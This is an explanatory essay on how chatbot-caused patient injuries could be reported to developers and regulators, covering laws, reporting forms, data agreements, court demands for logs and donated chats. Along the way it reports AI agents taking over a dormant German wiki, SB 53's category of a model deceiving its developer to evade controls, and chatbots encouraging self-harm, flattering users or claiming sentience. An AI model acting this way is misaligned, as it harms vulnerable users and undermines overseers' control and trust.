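California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to report every year, but these reports do not cover injuries. The law defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, so ChatGPT may well qualify.

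The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires companion chatbot operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to a crisis service. From 1 July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols. The reports can't include personal information about users, and the office will post the data online.

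A referral count measures how often the software detected a risk and displayed a notice, not how many people were harmed. One person may see 20 notices, and a novelist researching a suicide scene may see several. The count leaves out conversations in which the chatbot missed the danger and encouraged the user.

A chatbot that is better at recognising suicide risk can therefore look worse because it issues more notices. Suppose two chatbots each have 5,000 conversations in which a user is at risk of suicide. The first recognises 90% of them and issues 4,500 notices, while the second recognises 30% and issues 1,500. Someone comparing the published figures might think that the second chatbot's users were safer, although it missed 3,500 of these conversations and the first missed only 500.

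SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, which may make the figures somewhat more comparable. Hospitals could help test these methods by checking whether patients admitted after a suicide attempt had seen a crisis-line notice, but the law gives hospitals no role. The required reports also wouldn't include the bromide poisoning, since the user in that conversation didn't need a crisis line.

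### Laws aimed at catastrophes

California's SB 53 does require incident reports, from developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), and this results in death or injury
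- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be one of the listed types, such as help with making a biological weapon or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

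The bromide case doesn't meet any of these definitions. Nobody stole the model, and a chatbot that gives bad advice in an ordinary conversation is not out of its developer's control. The law probably wouldn't apply even if 60 people had eaten sodium bromide, because dietary advice isn't one of the types it lists. A doctor could use the state's channel for public reports of critical safety incidents, but a report about one poisoned patient would be outside its scope.

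New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended in 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53, is similar but will give developers only 72 hours to report. Mengesha and colleagues say both laws cover a handful of developers and only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control. They found that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York required AI-specific incident reports.

*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists 16 narrower laws on chatbots enacted in 15 states, including SB 243. Among other things, these laws cover reminders that the user isn't talking to a human, protections for minors and protocols for responding to self-harm. Some bills in the tracker require companies to send transparency reports to a state attorney general or publish them on their websites. A company could complete such a report by describing its safeguards, without mentioning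 anyone who was injured.

### Forms that a clinician can use

Clinicians can also report a case voluntarily. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI. OpenAI's content-reporting form accepts safety incidents and has six to nine required fields. The Anthropic and Google forms it examined are for security vulnerabilities, not patient injuries. Only three of the 12 accept anonymous reports. Most of the systems either ask only for the model's name or leave further details to free text, although developers said they also need the model's version and how the person accessed it.

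Researchers found little evidence that developers share the reports they receive with competitors. Different companies' models often have the same faults, so if ChatGPT discourages a patient from taking an antipsychotic, other developers should test their models for the same fault. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers for a central clearinghouse that would pass reports between companies.

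FLARE-AI is the researchers' own reporting form. The reporter first states whether harm has already happened, whether someone with bad intentions could exploit the problem, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. They then fill in six required fields and can fill in others, up to about 30 in total. They can download the finished report without the system storing it, or send it to several developers, agencies and databases at once.

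Sending one report to many recipients is convenient for security researchers but risky for hospitals, because a patient's authorisation to share information with OpenAI wouldn't cover a public database, and each extra recipient might identify the patient. The FLARE-AI form stops reports about child sexual abuse material and directs people elsewhere, and it could do something similar for identifiable health information. The researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations but list no hospitals or patient groups among them. They haven't yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, and they don't intend it to meet legal reporting duties.

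The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a common reporting framework that could make reports from different countries easier to compare. The framework has 29 fields, seven of them required. The European Commission (2025) tries to align its draft guidance on Article 73 with the framework wherever possible.

### Incident databases and public health methods

Without systematic reports, researchers mostly rely on two databases built from news stories, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The first had 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Anyone can submit an incident to it, so a doctor could add a published case report, but patient details that aren't already public don't belong there.

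Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested how well news coverage tracks the real number of incidents. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision within 10 days, as well as the miles their cars drive. The researchers compared these reports with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. In 54% of months the database had no incidents, while companies reported at least one collision every month.

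They also sorted each month into one of six phases borrowed from epidemiology, ranging from no recorded cases through rapid expansion to rare and controlled. The two sources agreed on the phase barely more often than expected by chance. The comparison is a little unfair to the database, because the press usually covers deaths but not minor collisions. But crashes happen in public, and reporters are much less likely to hear about a patient who quietly stops taking a medicine on a chatbot's advice.

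The mileage figures also made it possible to calculate incidents per mile. The number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while the cars drove more, so this rate appeared to fall, though the decline was not statistically significant. Calculating a rate for chatbot harms requires a similar denominator, such as the number of conversations about suicide.

Mengesha and colleagues attempted this for US conversations in which people sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that there were 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of the conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of conversations with a harmful reply therefore rose by two-thirds, while their share fell from 60% to 33%.

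These figures are very rough. The researchers applied OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT to every chatbot, and they used OpenAI's scores on "challenging" conversations, which probably overstates how often replies to ordinary ones are harmful. Allowing for uncertainty, they gave a 59% chance that use was rising while harm per conversation was falling. The estimates count harmful replies, not injuries, so they can't show how many people hurt themselves.

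News databases were even less useful for estimating the total. After removing duplicates and general articles, the researchers found one individual case in the OECD's data for 2024 and three for 2025. Their software estimated that the 2025 entries in the AI Incident Database represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, but almost all of these came from two entries, one of them based on OpenAI's estimate of users with suicidal thoughts. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that measuring such private harms requires surveys and company data.

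### The case for mandatory reports and the objections

The self-driving comparison is good evidence that news reports and volunteers can't replace a legal duty to report. A company has little reason to publicise an injury that might lead to a lawsuit, and a duty that applies to all its competitors reduces the disadvantage of disclosing one. The comparison shows that compulsory reports give a fuller record, but not that they make products safer.

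The objection that a broad duty would flood regulators is especially strong for chatbots. If developers had to report every user with signs of suicidal planning, OpenAI alone might have to report more than a million people a week. Each report would also expose private information to more people. A narrow duty of the kind Gailmard and colleagues propose would avoid most of these reports. It could cover deaths and injuries that needed hospital treatment, where someone has given a specific reason to suspect that the chatbot contributed.

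Companies may also interpret the definitions in their own favour, as DeVerna and colleagues warn. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant website for two months and made about 18,000 posts there. OpenAI eventually sent the Commission a report, but it was unclear which deadline applied, if any, because nobody had shown measurable harm. If a patient were injured, the dispute would be about cause. A developer could decide, without seeing the medical record, that its model's advice didn't lead to the injury.

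The hardest problem is that developers can only report incidents they know about, so a developer that doesn't look hard has less to report. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered the activity on the German website. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incomplete information. The fines give developers more reason to report known incidents fully than to search for new ones.

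Hospitals could reduce this problem by sending the same account of the case, with names removed, to both the AI Office and the developer. The AI Office could then check whether the developer had followed up and reported it.

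## Data-sharing agreements and one case followed through four routes

Incident-reporting laws put few limits on what a developer does with a hospital's report after receiving it. Privacy law adds some limits, more in Europe than in the United States, and a written agreement has to set the rest. For a hospital-deployed tool, these terms belong in the supplier's contract. The hospital and the developer need a separate agreement for a consumer chatbot, preferably signed before the first case, since lawyers could take months to negotiate it.

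### What the agreement should require

| Term | What the developer agrees to | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Safety purpose | Use the report only to investigate and repair the fault | The report ends up in market research or product planning |
| No re-identification or account matching | Not look for the patient or the account without the patient's authorisation | A diagnosis becomes attached to a chatbot account |
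| No training or marketing | Keep the patient's details out of training data and advertising | A model repeats details of the case, or the patient sees advertisements for psychiatric drugs |
| Named staff | Let only listed employees open the report | People with no part in the repair read it |
| Retention limit | Delete the report by a set date and confirm this | A file nobody needs remains available to hackers and lawyers |
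| Audit | Log every access and let an outsider check the log | Nobody discovers that the developer broke the other terms |
| Breach notice | Tell the hospital within days about a leak or a legal demand | The hospital hears too late to warn the patient or object |
| Publication rights | Let the hospital publish its findings without approval | The company keeps an embarrassing case quiet |
| Duty to report back | Say whether it reproduced the fault, what it changed and how it tested the change | The hospital never learns whether its report helped |

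Some of these terms can hinder the repair. A complete ban on matching would stop the developer from finding the faulty conversation, so the agreement could allow one search if the patient authorises it, and require staff to keep the result separate from the account. A complete ban on training would also hinder the repair, because developers often fix a model by training it further. The agreement should forbid training on the patient's own words but allow training and testing on invented conversations that show the same fault.

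Recent lawsuits suggest why hospitals should specify who may read the data they share and whether the company may train models on it. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* covers a proposed class action alleging that outside companies review ChatGPT conversations without users' consent. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* covers another, which alleges that OpenAI trained models on children's conversations without valid consent. These are allegations, but a written term would at least make clear what the company had promised the hospital.

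Hospitals have signed agreements with AI developers before, though for other purposes. *Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2020), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, describes one from December 2016. The University of Chicago gave Google the records of every adult its hospital had treated between January 2010 and June 2016, so that Google could train models to predict readmissions and other medical events. The records included dates of treatment and free-text notes. In return, the university got a perpetual licence to use the trained models for its own non-commercial research. *Matt Dinerstein v. Google LLC*, midpage's summary of the 2023 appeal, adds that the university removed direct identifiers and that the agreement prohibited Google from identifying anyone.

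Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, sued anyway. He argued that Google could identify patients by comparing the treatment dates with location data from their phones, though he didn't claim that it had done so. The court dismissed the suit, and so did a federal appeals court, as *Health Care AI and Patient Privacy* (2024) explains.

The Google agreement would be a poor model for chatbot reports, because its whole purpose was to train a product. The risk Dinerstein described is also greater when the recipient already holds the patient's chats. Dinerstein based part of his case on the hospital's paperwork, including a privacy notice in which the hospital promised to get written permission before selling medical information. A hospital should check its notices before it signs anything with a developer.

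### Demands from courts and regulators

A contract binds only the parties who sign it, and a court can order a developer to hand over material that the contract requires it to protect. In May 2025, the magistrate judge in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, even if users had asked for the deletion or privacy laws required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*). A similar order could override the retention limit in a hospital's agreement.

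The plaintiffs then asked for 120 million logs. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, and later proposed to search these and hand over only those involving the plaintiffs' work. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million in November 2025, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The judges considered users' privacy but thought three safeguards were enough: the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI keeps, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order restricted its use. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs in March.

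The district judge also pointed out that users had given their data to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phone calls investigators had secretly recorded. A patient might have a stronger claim to privacy if her hospital reported her case to the company without asking her, but a court might still decide that a protective order was enough.

Courts can also make a named person's conversations public. In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Survivors, witnesses and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December a California judge refused to keep Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT logs sealed. She ordered their release on 8 December, with narrow redactions for material such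 as advice on making weapons. OpenAI had cited provincial privacy law and the US Stored Communications Act, but failed to show that the Act covers ChatGPT. If a developer had attached a hospital report to an account like this, lawyers would probably have asked for the report too.

Regulators have similar powers. In October 2026 the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic while investigating possible consumer protection violations, an agency spokesperson confirmed (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The demands followed incidents in which AI models had hacked websites, and there is no sign that the FTC wants hospital reports. But a developer that kept hospital reports with its records of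 other safety incidents might have to hand them over. Companies can contest such demands, as OpenAI has done with an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

An agreement can still limit the damage by requiring the developer to notify the hospital of a demand and to ask the court for a protective order. National Law Review advises organisations to specify in their contracts what a supplier keeps, for how long, and how it would de-identify data for a court.

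The developer protects patients most reliably by keeping less data. Once it has built a test from a report, it can delete the report. It has to set the deletion schedule before any lawsuit, because deleting files during one can look like destroying evidence. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that news organisations asked a judge to sanction OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs.

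### Why hospitals and developers hesitate

Reporting a chatbot's advice brings a hospital little direct benefit and some legal risk. If the hospital misjudges the privacy rules, it may have to notify the patient of a breach. The patient's lawyer might also use the report to question why staff had never asked about chatbots at earlier appointments. Even a weak claim takes time to defeat. Dinerstein sued in 2019, and the appeal did not end until 2023. A cautious hospital lawyer may therefore advise against sending a report that no law requires.

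Developers have their own reasons to avoid these reports. A company that knows about an injury may have to tell a regulator, repair the fault and explain to a jury why it didn't act sooner. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 but didn't alert the police, and she opened another. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting them. A cynical lawyer could conclude that a company faces less legal risk if it never detects such an account.

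A developer that avoids learning about injuries takes a risk, because patients, relatives and journalists can expose them anyway, and the fault will go on hurting people until then. Lawmakers could discourage this by treating a developer as aware of a report from the day it arrives, and could also protect hospitals that report in good faith. Without new legislation, an agreement can at least require the developer to acknowledge each report within a few days, so that it can't later claim not to have seen it.

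### Conversations donated by users

A user can avoid many of these obstacles by exporting a conversation and giving it to researchers. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied logs from 19 people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some logs came through an online survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and others through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Identifiers were removed from the Human Line Project logs before the researchers saw them.

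The logs contained 391,562 messages, too many for the researchers to label by hand. They read samples and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing a suicidal thought or claiming to be sentient. A Gemini model then scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted a code. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match.

The researchers compared 560 of the model's decisions with those of human raters, and the model agreed with the majority of raters 77.9% of the time. But in the half of the test that used randomly chosen messages, the model reported 49 matches while the human raters found 25. The study's percentages may therefore be too high, though the error varies between codes.

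The model classified 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of chatbots' messages as misrepresenting the chatbot as sentient. More than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic, a category that includes praise and dismissing evidence against the user's ideas. Conversations tended to continue for more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Users who are already attached to a chatbot may both write romantic messages and stay longer, so this doesn't show that such messages keep people talking.

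Two researchers checked every user message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 flagged for suicide or self-harm and 82 of 133 flagged for violence. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of the confirmed self-harm cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Moore and colleagues give two conflicting figures for how often chatbots encouraged violence, 33.3% and 17%. The lower figure may be a mistake, since chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases, which rounds to 17%.

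The study can't show how common any of this is among chatbot users. Its participants all volunteered, many came from a support group, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions. Two people contributed 48% of the messages. The study also had no official diagnoses or medical outcomes, which a hospital could have supplied. OpenAI helped fund the work, and its models produced most of the conversations that the researchers could trace to a model.

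When a patient donates ChatGPT conversations, the hospital should ask for ChatGPT's original export rather than a PDF, and help the patient remove unrelated conversations from it. The export records the model and the time of each message, which a PDF doesn't, and the researchers couldn't tell which model nearly half of the participants had used. The export also keeps replies that the user asked ChatGPT to regenerate, and hidden messages that can influence what the user sees.

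Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised data on adverse events with independent researchers and public health authorities through secure repositories. The shared data would include borderline cases in which nobody reported harm, because these might reveal early warning signs. Such a repository could cover people who never join a support group or answer a survey. But the company would decide which conversations to include, usually without knowing what happened to the user.

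### When consent is difficult

People with psychosis can often make some decisions for themselves. A clinician generally has to judge whether the patient can understand this particular request, weigh it up and communicate a choice. This judgement is especially difficult if the delusion concerns the chatbot or its maker. Some people in Moore and colleagues' study feared that someone would erase their chatbot, which they believed was conscious. A patient with that belief might donate the logs to prove that the chatbot is alive, or refuse in order to protect it.

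The decision to share can usually wait until the patient recovers, but the conversation may disappear in the meantime, so the hospital could help the patient export a copy. The consent form should name the company but not the employees who will read the report, because one user in the study believed that OpenAI was committing genocide and wrote about killing its staff.

A parent usually signs for a child, but a teenager may have told a chatbot things she was hiding from her parents, and they would find out if they read the logs before agreeing to donate them. Where the law allows, a clinician could describe the logs to the parents in general terms, ask the teenager separately and drop the request if she objects.

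HIPAA protects a US hospital record for 50 years after the patient's death, but a personal representative can authorise its release. Whether the representative can also open the patient's chatbot account is a separate question. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts she kept from her family, and someone in her position might not have wanted relatives to share the conversation. The relatives may reasonably think preventing another death matters more. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the judge noted that no individual or body in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest in the logs. A donation scheme could appoint someone to argue for a dead user's privacy before it accepts a conversation.

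Conversations also describe partners, colleagues and children who haven't agreed to have their information shared. Moore and colleagues used software to replace names, email addresses and phone numbers with invented ones, and they won't release the full logs. These steps protect a patient's husband from most strangers, but a researcher who knows the couple could still recognize him. Donors could leave out conversations that are mainly about someone else.

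### Ruth's case

Ruth is an invented patient, a 41-year-old American with bipolar disorder who had been well on lithium for six years. For four months she talked to a consumer chatbot most evenings, at first about a novel she was writing. When she complained that lithium dulled her imagination, the chatbot agreed and called stopping it a brave experiment. Five weeks later her sister brought her to hospital with severe mania and almost no lithium in her blood. The sister told the staff about the chatbot.

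The table compares four routes for this evidence. The delays are rough estimates.

| Route | What the developer learns | Who could identify Ruth | Legal basis in the US | Likely delay | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct report to the developer | The conversation, the model version and the injury | The developer's named staff | Ruth's signed authorisation | Weeks, mostly until she can sign | She can't or won't sign |
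| Report through a trusted intermediary | The kind of advice and the kind of injury | The intermediary; possibly the developer, by searching its logs | A report to a public health authority or its contractor | One to six months | No existing body clearly has this job for consumer chatbots |
| Federated query | Whether chatbot users stopped lithium more often than other patients | Her own hospital | Research with a waiver of authorisation, or public health work | A year or more | Notes often don't mention chatbot use |
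| Consented chat donation | How the advice developed over four months | The researchers; the developer, if they quote her | Ruth's consent, with an authorisation for her medical record | Several months to a year | Few patients donate, and those who do aren't typical |

In Europe, Ruth's explicit consent could support the direct report and the donation. The intermediary and the federated query would usually depend on national law.

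The direct report is the best route for a quick repair. With Ruth's authorisation and account address, an engineer could find the conversation and try the same messages on the current model within a day. If the model still encourages people to stop lithium, every week of delay puts other users at risk. While Ruth is too ill to sign, the hospital could warn the developer about this kind of advice without describing any patient. The developer would have less information, but it could start testing.

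An intermediary can recognise a pattern that no single hospital would see. If two other hospitals reported patients who had stopped a mood stabiliser on the same chatbot's advice, the intermediary could tell the developer about all three cases without passing on any details specific to Ruth. The strongest argument for creating one is that it could also ask other developers to test their own models. But without a conversation to examine, the developer might reply that it can't reproduce the problem.

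In a federated query, Ruth would be one row in her hospital's table. Researchers could ask many hospitals how often patients with bipolar disorder had stopped lithium before admission, and whether chatbot users had stopped more often than other patients. The answer would come too late to protect the next patient, and it wouldn't show what any chatbot had said. But individual reports can't show how common a harm is. If the developer searched its logs and found 2,000 conversations like Ruth's, it still wouldn't know whether 20 or 500 of those users had stopped their medication. Hospital data could help answer that, and repeating the query could show whether fewer patients stopped lithium after the repair.

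A donated log would show how Ruth came to trust the advice. The remark about a brave experiment might look minor on its own, but less so after months of the chatbot telling her that her novel was a work of genius. A developer could find this pattern in its own logs, but independent researchers can publish it whether or not the developer agrees. They could also compare Ruth's log with conversations from other companies' chatbots.

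### Combining the routes

The direct report and the donation both require Ruth's permission, so a clinician could explain them in the same meeting. Separate forms would let her help the researchers even if she didn't want the company to see her diagnosis.

The donation also works well with an intermediary, whose staff could use Ruth's log to write an invented test conversation for the developer. With the full log, they would have to guess much less than a hospital working from her clinical history. If the test didn't reproduce the fault, they could ask Ruth to release the original log. This would be slower than a direct report, so it makes most sense when the advice is unlikely to kill someone soon or when Ruth distrusts the developer.

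A federated query is most useful after one of the other routes has produced a well-documented case. Researchers wouldn't think to look for chatbot users who had stopped lithium until somebody had described one. With Ruth's case, they would know which drug, diagnosis and period to study. Hospitals would also have a reason to start asking patients with bipolar disorder about chatbots, and unless they asked, the query would miss most similar cases.

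Using several routes at once adds risks. An alert might describe the advice, a research paper might quote one sentence, and her hospital might publish a count showing a single case in March. Each could be safe alone, but the developer might identify Ruth by combining them. The developer might also count her as three patients and see a pattern that doesn't exist. A single case number for all of Ruth's releases would let the intermediary count her once, check what was already public, and contact the right recipients if she withdrew her consent.
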